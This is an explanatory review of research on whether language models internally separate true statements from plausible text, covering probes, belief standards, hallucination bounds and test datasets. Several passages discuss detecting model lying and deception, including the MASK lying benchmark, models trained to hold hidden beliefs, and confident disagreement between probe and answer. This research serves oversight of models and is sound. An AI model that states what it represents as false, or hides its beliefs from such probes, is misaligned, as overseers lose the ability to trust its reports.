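# Do language models distinguish truth from plausible text internally?

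## What it would mean for a model to tell truth from plausible text

Large language models are computer programs that predict text. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they can produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Since about 2022, a number of research groups have searched inside the models for signals that separate true statements from false ones. A developer could use such a signal to catch plausible falsehoods while the model is running. But true sentences are usually also familiar, likely and widely believed, so a signal for any of those properties could be mistaken for a signal for truth.

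### From text to activations

Developers train a model in two phases. In the first, pre-training, they take a passage from a book, a website or a piece of code and feed the model its opening. The model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. This rewards the model for predicting the text, even when the text is false. If the author of a forum post thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, then "Sydney" is the right prediction where the post names the capital.

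In the second phase, post-training, developers adjust the weights towards answers that people rate as helpful and accurate, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Claude's developer Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The search for a truth signal concerns what happens between the input and the prediction, though some critics hold that a word predictor cannot judge truth at all.

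Take the input "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of (typically) several thousand numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms the vector at each position. Each layer adds its output to the vector already there:

x(next layer) = x(this layer) + output of this layer

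This running sum is the residual stream, and the numbers in it are activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Information flows only forwards through the text, so the vector at "The" can hold nothing about Sydney. The vector at the last word or the full stop can hold information about the whole sentence. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) therefore reason that if a model computes whether a sentence is true, researchers should look for the result at the end of the sentence.

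The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Researchers run many statements with known labels through the model, save the activations for each one, and fit the probe to predict the label. A simple probe computes

p(true) = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector w picks out a direction in activation space. If true statements lie further along it than false ones, it is a truth direction. The probe never sees the sentence. The same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare the exercise to working out from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim that he or she is thinking about.

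Researchers often score a truth probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the probe usually scores false statements higher, so the activations do carry information about truth but the probe's sign is wrong. Transfer is a probe's performance on kinds of statements absent from its training data.

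### Four sentences about a capital

Text is plausible if it is likely or fitting given the words before it and the model's training data. A statement is true if it matches the world, regardless of what the model or the context contains. Four sentences about one capital cover the combinations of true or false with plausible or implausible.

| | Plausible | Implausible or surprising |
|---|---|---|
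| **True** | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | The capital of Australia is not Lisbon. |
| **False** | The capital of Australia is Sydney. | The capital of Australia is Lisbon. |

The Sydney sentence is plausible but false. It repeats a common mistake, and Sydney very often appears next to the word "Australia". The "not Lisbon" sentence is true, but few people would have a reason to write it. Negation produces many cases like these. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives the example "The city of Paris is not in", where the most probable country to come next is France, which makes the sentence false.

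A probe that detects truth and a probe that detects likelihood will both score well if they are tested only on "is Canberra" (true and likely) and "is Lisbon" (false and unlikely). Their answers differ on "is Sydney" (false but likely) and "not Lisbon" (true but unlikely), both of which the likelihood probe gets wrong. Researchers can't determine which kind of probe they have unless the test set includes sentences of these two kinds.

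All this holds for sentences standing alone, but context can make a false sentence the plausible one. If the line belongs to a bluffing tourist in a novel, "Sydney" may be the fitting answer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah discuss a similar case, in which a character in a story states that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have known better and wanted the character to err, may have had the fact wrong too, or may have chosen the number for another reason, such as passing a coded message to readers. The printed sentence is the same in each case. If a language model is the author, the question is whether its activations still represent the right temperature while it writes the wrong one.

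Characters from the past raise the same issue. A model that plays a scholar from 1500 should say that the Sun goes round the Earth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studies statements that people of a past era believed, and describes them as plausible-sounding falsehoods. Users supply context as well. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) write prompts in which a user claims expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and then states an answer. When that answer is wrong, the polite continuation is to agree with it, which would be false. They also use a prompt that tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that false statements are the expected ones.

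Fiction also complicates the vocabulary. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in *The Lord of the Rings* but describes something that never happened. Ying and colleagues call this fictional truth and study it alongside definitional, empirical, logical and ethical truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge and "contextual truthfulness" for agreement with a source or scenario in the prompt. A sentence can therefore be contextually truthful but false, so a high "truthfulness" score may mean only that the probe detects agreement with the story.

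Levinstein and Herrmann point out that asking a model what it really thinks cannot, by itself, settle whether it distinguishes truth from plausible text. The model's answer depends on everything the prompt includes and omits, and the request is itself part of the prompt. Researchers therefore study the model's activations, although these also depend on the context.

### Three things a "truth signal" could be

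Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and a model answers "Sydney". A researcher could ask whether the statement is true, whether the model answered correctly, or whether the model gave an answer that it internally represents as false. Papers on truth signals address all three questions, often in similar words, but a probe that works for one may not work for the others.

Marks and Tegmark study the truth of statements in the input. They use only declarative sentences, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and exclude even "What country is Paris in? France", because a question with an answer attached is not a statement. Labels for this sense of truth come from an atlas or a dictionary and are the same for every model.

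Labels for the correctness of a model's own answer depend on both what the model answered and the task. Marks and Tegmark mention a model that is asked for a wrong answer about Paris and replies "Paris is in Egypt". The reply follows the instruction but is false, so a probe for whether the model did what the user wanted should give a different result from a probe for truth. On ordinary questions, the two probes would almost always give the same result.

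The third sense requires a definition of what a model represents as false, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) offers one. A statement φ is false for the model if P(not-φ | K) reaches some threshold, where K is the probabilistic knowledge the model acquired in training. If neither φ nor not-φ reaches the threshold, φ is neither true nor false for the model. The definition doesn't depend on whether φ is actually true. A model that absorbed a common mistake in training could represent "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as true, and its wrong answer "Sydney" would then match what it represents as true.

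Lying belongs to this third sense, though its definitions differ slightly. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* treats lies as a subset of untruths. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Sydney is Australia's capital and answers "Canberra" in order to deceive. This is a lie under the MASK definition but not under the other, because the answer is true. The MASK definition suits a lie detector better, since the detector is meant to catch a mismatch between what the model believes and what it says.

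Researchers can't look up a model's beliefs, so they have to infer them. *The MASK Benchmark* takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives when not pressured to lie, provided that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) uses models trained to hold hidden beliefs and checks those beliefs in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Either method can mislabel what a model believes, which can make a probe look worse than it is.

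A clash between a probe and an answer is also weaker evidence of lying than it looks. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, separate three ways in which a probe can be right where the model's answer is wrong:

- The answer is confident and the probe is close to undecided, which they call confabulation.
- Both are confident and they disagree. Liu and colleagues call this "deception", in quotation marks, because they make no claim about intentions.
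- Probe and answer are each better on different groups of questions, which they call heterogeneity.

Only confident disagreement resembles a lie. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) objects to using truth probes as lie detectors because some deception involves no false statement. For example, a perfect truth probe would not flag "Sydney has a parliament house", which is true because the state parliament is there, even though it would mislead someone who had asked about Australia's capital.

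### Standards for a dependable boundary

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation should meet four standards to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. To distinguish truth from plausible text, a representation should also be independent of likelihood and stable when the context changes.

| Standard | What it requires | Tests that bear on it |
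|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The signal matches the facts on settled statements that the model should know | Labelled statements; the model's own confident errors; checks of uncertainty signals against actual mistakes |
| Coherence | The signal respects logic and survives rewording | Negations, "and" and "or" sentences, paraphrases |
| Uniformity | One decoding rule works for every subject | Transfer to new subjects, other kinds of truth and harder questions |
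| Use | The model draws on the signal to produce its output | Steering (adding a vector to the activations during a run) and ablation (removing a direction from them) |
| Independence from likelihood | The signal follows truth where truth and likelihood part | "Is Sydney" and "not Lisbon" sentences; comparison with a probe for likelihood |
| Stability | Context moves the signal only by supplying evidence | Prompts that contradict the facts, role-play, long conversations |

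Accuracy is on the list because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but decided that reasonableness is too hard to test. But testing accuracy requires labels that nobody disputes, which excludes free will, string theory and many other topics people would like to ask about. A probe can also score well by detecting something other than truth, because on a set of settled facts, "true", "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online" apply to nearly the same sentences.

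The four standards describe belief, so a good reading of belief should be wrong wherever the model believes something false. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an accurate belief probe will mark that sentence as true. People who want to catch hallucinations need to detect these errors too, so confident errors should be tested separately.

Coherence needs no answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's confidence that it is even and its confidence that it is odd should add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann show why passing such checks proves little. For any property P that a sentence x might have,

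Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not-x or not-P(x)) = 1

Coherent probabilities alone can't establish that a signal tracks truth, although incoherent ones can rule it out. For example, a signal that tracks whether a statement is commonly believed could have perfectly coherent probabilities, even though common beliefs can be false.

Uniformity matters in practice because people want to use a probe where they have no labels, and they can do so only if the rule that worked on cities also works on medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein count two decoding schemes, even along a single direction, if truth points one way for one subject and the opposite way for another. They grant that a model might track truth piecemeal, with no single representation of it. Ying and colleagues caution that when a probe trained on one subject fails on another, a general direction may still exist that the training data did not single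 out.

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate why it matters whether a model uses a representation with the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. A nephew who reverses every tip will forecast well, and his forecasts will depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what the uncle believes, because the uncle trades on his own tips. Similarly, a probe can predict truth from a model's activations without capturing what the model believes. Testing whether the model uses a representation requires changing it and seeing how the model responds. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and asking what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper over an umbrella, that is evidence that it was using the representation. Ying and colleagues, by contrast, define truth directions by what the activations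 encode, without requiring that the model use them. That may be enough for monitoring a model, but not for correcting it by editing the signal.

Independence from likelihood is a separate requirement from accuracy, because a probe can be accurate on thousands of statements without it if they are all like the Canberra and Lisbon examples. To control for this, Marks and Tegmark took text that makes no factual claim and ended it with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. A probe trained on that text learns likelihood and nothing about facts, so it provides a baseline that a truth probe should beat. The standard allows some correlation with likelihood, because true sentences are often the likely ones.

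Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether to add stability to their criteria. They thought the philosophy was unsettled and the measuring tools were too new, though they allowed that some beliefs should perhaps survive new information within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) make the case for adding it in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worry about construct validity, meaning whether a measure captures what it is named after. A direction that corresponds to factuality in short prompts may mean something else after a user has declared that today is opposite day. If the direction flips, the model may have changed what it represents as true, or it may be playing a part, and the probe score would be the same either way. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to quantify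 persistence using a threshold of support specific to the model, the subject and the probe.

A useful signal should still move when the model gets new evidence. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for updating beliefs, the probability of a claim A after learning E should equal the earlier probability of A given E, or P₁(A) = P₀(A | E). News that the Australian parliament had voted to move the capital should therefore shift the signal, while being told it is opposite day should not, because that isn't evidence about Australia. The user with a doctorate who names the wrong answer falls between these cases. An expert's opinion is some evidence, and how far it should move the signal depends on how well the model already knew the answer.

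## Whether training on text can produce a truth signal

Some researchers conclude that pre-training can't produce a truth signal because it rewards predicting false text as well as true text. Others expect one because facts make text easier to predict. Before fitting probes, researchers can use both arguments to predict where a truth signal should fail.

### The argument that models only complete patterns

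Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens. At each step, a sampling program picks a token according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. After "The capital of Australia is", both "Canberra" and "Sydney" have some chance of coming next. Developers can change the sampling rule to make unlikely tokens more or less frequent, but no setting depends on which continuation is true. They therefore see "no internal symmetry break" between true and false continuations. On this view, hallucination is how the system normally works, answers are true when the likely words happen to match the world, and a larger model would only estimate the likelihoods better.

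Epistemia is their name for the resulting condition, in which plausibility replaces evaluation and users feel that they know something nobody has judged. It doesn't depend on error rates, so even a correct answer can be an instance of Epistemia.

Behind this diagnosis is a list of seven "fault lines" between human and machine judgment. Four of them bear on truth:

- Grounding: people start from perception and social contact, while models start from text.
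- Experience: people remember events and have an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, while models have statistical associations between words.
- Causality: people reason with causal models, while models rely on correlations.
- Metacognition: people can notice that they don't know something and withhold judgment, while models must always produce an output.

The other three (parsing, motivation and value) concern how the input is divided up and what the judge cares about.

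The random walk describes the model's output but leaves out the computation that sets the probabilities, which is where a truth signal would be. Cabitza and Colombo (2026) object in *Beyond Epistemia* that this description is too coarse, because each probability depends on representations that the model builds over many layers. A model can sample "Sydney" and "Canberra" from the same distribution even if its activations distinguish the true continuation from the false one. Whether they do is an empirical question that the random walk description doesn't settle.

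Cabitza and Colombo mainly object to the comparison, in which the human has instruments, archives, colleagues and institutions, while the model has been stripped of its search tools, its users and the organisations that check its output. People also mistake correlations for causes and are overconfident, and they depend on written records, replication and review to catch their errors. Celi (2026), in *Understanding Is Not in the Text*, questions the grounding requirement because much of what people know reaches them through language and inference. For example, few people who know that Canberra is Australia's capital have gone there to check. These replies weaken the claim that a system without a body can't take part in producing knowledge, but they don't show that a model has a truth signal. Cabitza, Colombo and Celi all accept that models take no responsibility for what they generate.

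Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that models lack metacognition entirely is easier to test, and it looks too strong. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) finds that models have partial success at metacognition, with substantial gaps, and that results on calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) vary by task.

### Truth as a means to prediction

Levinstein and Herrmann had already answered two earlier versions of the argument. Emily Bender and colleagues had called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and Murray Shanahan had argued in 2022 that a system which only models what words follow others can't be sensitive to truth. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that this confuses a goal with the means to it. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies, because accurate beliefs help her make money. Similarly, a model might track truth because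 that improves its predictions. If a travel guide reads, "To see the national parliament, take the road from Sydney to", a model that has stored Canberra as Australia's capital will predict the next word better.

They do not conclude that models have beliefs. Biologists and philosophers have described environments in which accurate beliefs do not help an organism, and some in which it does better with no beliefs at all. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how strongly next-token prediction favours accuracy.

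Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss some evidence from Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the game Othello. Probes could still read from its activations whether each square on the board was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. So a model can represent a state of affairs that its training text never describes, if that state helps to predict the text. Goldstein and Levinstein also report less favorable findings, including work suggesting that Othello-GPT uses thousands of narrow rules to get from the state of the board to a move.

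Othello is a favourable case, though. The moves in a game record really happened, so the model never has to separate accurate reports of the board from mistaken ones. Ordinary text contains both, so a model trained on it needs some further training pressure to develop a signal that distinguishes them. For some sentences, no amount of pressure would be enough.

### Sentences about the probe itself

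One such class comes from logic. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all of its own sentences. Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, applies the idea to probes with this sentence:

"The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

A probe must be wrong about a sentence stating that the probe outputs FALSE on that same sentence. If the probe outputs TRUE, the sentence is false because it misreports the output. If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true because it reports the output correctly. This construction works for any probe that English can describe, whether it uses a single direction or a large neural network.

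A probe that gives scores between 0 and 1 avoids the simplest version of the liar paradox. Let x be the score of "This sentence is not true." Negation turns x into 1 − x, so a consistent score must satisfy x = 1 − x, which gives ½. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" is still paradoxical, because a score below 0.5 would make the sentence true and a score of 0.5 or more would make it false.

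Jansma also ran the attack on a small scale. A probe for Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, was trained on 120 labelled sentences and classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly. Its errors were on arithmetic sentences, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". Its scores on the paradoxical sentences were erratic. Self-reference alone didn't cause this, since the probe classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly.

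The proof guarantees that a probe will make mistakes on sentences that describe its own output, but not on ordinary factual sentences. A probe could make those mistakes and still be right about every capital city. Similarly, a fact-checker can't correctly rate the sentence "The fact-checker will rate this sentence false", but that doesn't make fact-checking impossible. Tarski's theorem also allows a complete definition of truth for a restricted language, provided the definition is stated in a richer one. Sentences about cities, elements and historical dates that never mention the probe form such a restricted language. The result rules out a perfect truth oracle, but researchers are looking for a dependable signal, which is a much weaker requirement.

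### Facts that the text does not settle

A more practical limit is that some facts are missing from the training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

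They explain such errors by linking the generation of statements to their classification. Take a set of plausible statements and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The classification test, which they call Is-It-Valid, mixes valid statements from the training distribution with an equal share of errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

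err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is its error rate on the test. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half the test. If the test wrongly accepts a fraction f of the errors, this adds only f/2 to err_iiv. But the model gives each of these f · |E| errors a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates one of them with probability greater than f. Wrongly rejected valid statements have a similar effect, because a calibrated model must assign the missing probability somewhere, and there are too few valid statements below the threshold to receive all of it.

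A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term in the version of the inequality for questions is 2/364, or about 0.005. If a model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements, its error rate when generating answers must be at least 0.20 − 0.005 − δ, or about 19% when δ is small. Pre-training tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

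The minimum classification error depends on how often facts appear in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pre-trained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning uses Alan Turing's estimator, in which the share of items seen once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. A model may well memorise a birthday that appears once, but many such birthdays imply many more that don't appear at all, and for those nothing distinguishes the right date from the other 364. The theorem subtracts a correction for finite data, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), derived a related bound for a setting without questions or "I don't know"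 answers.

This limit applies to probes as well. If the training data contain neither the date nor a pattern that would reveal it, no probe can recover it from the activations. The activations might contain a sign that the information is missing, but that would be an uncertainty signal rather than a truth signal. A model could use such a sign to avoid errors by answering "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated models that have had no training beyond pre-training. However, developers have little incentive to train models to answer this way, because nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for "I don't know".

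The bound doesn't rule out a truth signal for facts that come up often, such as Einstein's birthday. It also assumes error-free training data, so it doesn't explain how a model could separate a fact from a falsehood when its training text contains both.

### Reliable and unreliable sources

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) propose that models could learn a truth signal from patterns in who wrote the text. No source is right about everything, but sources that are right about vaccines may also tend to be right about the climate, and may share features such as a formal style. A model that predicts their text could group them into a "truthful persona", infer from the context whether one of them is writing, and continue the text accordingly. The hypothesis covers falsehoods that people have written down, such as conspiracy theories,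 but not those that a model makes up.

The first test used Alpaca, a chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A probe used the model's activations at the end of each question to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The probe reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 65%, better than guessing. Because the model had not yet answered, the probe can't have been detecting the truth of a statement. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it, as in "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?"

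They then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Training on false answers lowered the automated judge's figure to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't help. These results fit the idea of a general switch between truthful and untruthful modes, but a model could also improve without one by learning that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

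Joshi and colleagues found cleaner evidence in an artificial world of arithmetic. Each operator has two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose which one counts as true. Four simulated authors write equations. In one version of the world, two authors use the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and the other two use it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each author is truthful about a different set of operators, so none is reliable on all of them. The researchers trained a small four-layer transformer on each version. Probes were much better at predicting whether a model's answer to an unfinished equation would be true when the model had been trained on the version with consistently truthful authors. In this setting, a general truth signal depended on some authors being reliable across operators.

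### A world of four-token texts

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) leaves out writers and their styles and relies only on a correlation between statements. Its Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the second one better.

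To see whether this is enough to create a truth signal, they built texts of four tokens each, x y x' y'. The tokens x and x' are subjects, and y and y' are attributes, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise both are random draws from the list of attributes. Only the match between subject and attribute indicates which kind of text it is.

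The gain from detecting the kind of text is easy to calculate. Predicting a token to which the model gave probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits of training loss. Assume that the model has memorised all the correct attributes and that the list of attributes is very long. If it ignores the first pair, its best policy for the last token is to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and to spread the remaining 1 − ρ over the whole list. If it uses the first pair to tell true texts from false ones, it can be certain after a true pair and spread everything evenly after a false one. That saves log₂(1/ρ) bits on each true text and log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) bits on each false one. The average saving is the binary entropy of ρ:

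H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

| Share of true texts (ρ) | Saving per true text | Saving per false text | Average saving H₂(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.08 bits |

The incentive is greatest when half the texts are false, and it shrinks towards zero as falsehoods become rare.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer collects this saving. Attention averages a contribution from each token so far. After training, "France" contributes a component for its expected answer, Paris, and subtracts a component for itself. "Paris" does the reverse: it adds the component for France and subtracts the one for the answer Paris. When the two appear together, everything cancels. When "France" appears with "Rome", nothing does, and four components remain (France, Italy and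 the answers Paris and Rome). In symbols, if α₁ and α₂ are the sizes of the subject components and β₁ and β₂ those of the answer components,

‖match‖² = ‖mismatch‖² − 2α₁α₂ − 2β₁β₂

With all four sizes equal to 1, the squared length is 0 for a match and 4 for a mismatch.

Before any further processing, a linear probe can't use this difference in length, because it can only add a score for the subject to a score for the attribute. The total for France–Paris plus Italy–Rome then equals the total for France–Rome plus Italy–Paris, so the two true pairs can't both score above the two false ones. However, transformers also rescale their vectors to a standard length, a step called layer normalization. Part of the vector marks the token's position and is the same in every text. With the sizes above, the whole vector at the first attribute has length √2 for a match and √3 for a mismatch, so after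 rescaling the position component is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 in a true text and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 in a false one. A threshold between those values separates true texts from false ones, which makes the direction of the position component a truth direction. The rescaling also enlarges the prediction for the second attribute after a true pair, which makes the model more confident where confidence reduces its training loss.

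In a fuller version, where training also set the token vectors and the attention pattern, the truth signal appeared late in training. With 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches and then predicted the correct attribute with near certainty, even after a false pair. True and false texts abruptly became linearly separable after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the model became less confident after false pairs. This order makes sense because the model needs stored facts before it can compare the text with them. The signal took longer to appear at ρ = 0.999, and it never appeared when all the texts were true.

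Small transformers of 2, 5 and 9 layers went through the same two phases when trained on English sentences about one type of fact at a time. The researchers again placed true sentences alongside other true ones, and they didn't test whether a signal for one type of fact worked for another. They also tested for the predicted behaviour in Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text. The correct final word of a factual sentence was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. This matches the hypothesis's prediction but doesn't establish that Llama uses the same circuit, and the paper presents the toy model as one of several possible ways a truth signal could arise.

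It is less certain that falsehoods cluster in real text. The paper's evidence comes from MAVEN-FACT, 2,913 news articles in which annotators marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label are "certain-false". Two events from the same article are both certain-false in 0.09% of cases, against 0.044% if the labels were independent, so finding one such event raises the chance that another in the article is also certain-false from about 2% to about 4%. In the four-token world, one false attribute settles the status of the other, so the incentive to learn a truth signal would be far weaker in news text. The label also marks events that the article presents as not having happened, so an accurate report that two companies did not merge would count. The figures therefore show that denials cluster, and false claims may not cluster in the same way.

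### When most of the text is wrong

The toy model memorises the attribute that most often follows each subject, then compares each statement with what it has memorised. As Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge, "true" in this setup means "most frequent in training". The true attribute is always the most frequent one because the false attributes are random, so no single wrong answer becomes more common than the right one.

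A model can also learn mistakes that are common in its training text. If most of the text named Sydney as Australia's capital, the same mechanism would store Sydney as the answer. "Australia Sydney" would cancel, "Australia Canberra" would not, and the model would become less confident about whatever followed the correct statement. A probe fitted on accurate labels for other countries would score Sydney as true. It would have found a real signal inside the model, but one that tracks agreement with the majority of the text. Kalai and colleagues note that pre-trained models repeat errors from their training data, although post-training reduces some common misconceptions.

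Personas offer a partial solution. If the minority who write "Canberra" are also right about other subjects, a model could learn to associate Canberra with the reliable group. But in the arithmetic world, the researchers picked the true meanings at random, so the model could learn only which authors agreed with one another, and "truthful" was the researchers' name for one of the groups. For real-world text, Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that fits what most experts in a field accept, so the truthful group is reliable only to the extent that the experts are right.

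When a misconception is popular, most of the text contradicts both the experts and the facts. When the experts were also wrong and most of the text repeated their view, as with many discarded scientific theories in the writing of their time, a model would not find the truth by following either the most common claim or a reliable persona.

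## Writing test statements, including ones that are neither true nor false

A probe learns whatever best separates the sentences researchers labelled true from those they labelled false, so the choice of statements limits what any probe result can prove.

### Three collections of statements

The simplest way to write many statements is to build them from the facts in a table. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, did this for cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies. One row of the elements table gives "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". Swapping in the number from another row, chosen at random, gives a false version, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For a sixth topic, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, and removed 48 that at least one of two annotators questioned. The full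 True-False dataset has 6,084 sentences.

Random swaps rarely produce a mistake that people make. In one of the false animal sentences, for example, the whale has a tubular snout and digs up termites. False sentences in this set are therefore usually implausible too, so the set has many sentences like the Canberra and Lisbon ones but few like the Sydney one.

Marks and Tegmark measured how closely truth and plausibility go together in some of their datasets by correlating each statement's truth with the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gives it. The correlation was strongly positive for plain statements about cities and Spanish words, and inserting "not" made it strongly negative. They also wrote 1,980 comparisons between numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, leaving out multiples of ten. Likelihood is probably a weaker guide to truth here, since hardly any text compares sixty-one with seventy-four.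 But a probe could still learn "the first number is bigger", which matches truth in the "larger than" set and falsehood in the "smaller than" set.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions written to provoke imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely given a model's training text. Lin and colleagues tried an initial set on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write the other 380. Claims that hold only within a tradition, such as "Libras have friendly personalities", count as false. Larger models generally did worse on these questions but better on control questions with the same syntax, which suggests that the errors came from repeating misconceptions rather than from odd wording. Because the questions target GPT-3, researchers should check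 that a newer model still assigns high probability to the false answers.

| Set | Example | Truth and plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| True-False topics | Indium is in the Lanthanide group. (false) | Mostly rise together |
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. (false) | Rise together (r = 0.85) |
| Negated cities | The city of Paris is not in France. (false) | Opposed (r = −0.63) |
| Translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". (false) | Rise together (r = 0.95) |
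| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". (true) | Opposed (r = −0.89) |
| Comparisons | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. (false) | Probably a weak link |
| TruthfulQA | If you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of bad luck. (false) | Opposed by design |

### Rules for a fair set

Half the statements should be true, so that a probe can't beat chance just by favouring one label. In the True-False dataset, five of the six topics are exactly half true and the sixth, inventions, is 53% true, according to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), which replicates the original experiments. Individual words should be balanced too, because if most sentences ending in "China" were true, a probe could score well by detecting "China". Marks and Tegmark therefore sampled countries for the false statements at the same frequencies as in the true ones.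 For sentences that join two claims with "and", they made each claim true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that both are true half the time.

True and false statements should also come in pairs on the same topic. Each city in Marks and Tegmark's set appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one, so a probe can't identify the true sentences from the city alone. Researchers should put a statement and its negation either both in the training data or both in the test data. Otherwise, the probe may be tested on a fact it was trained on.

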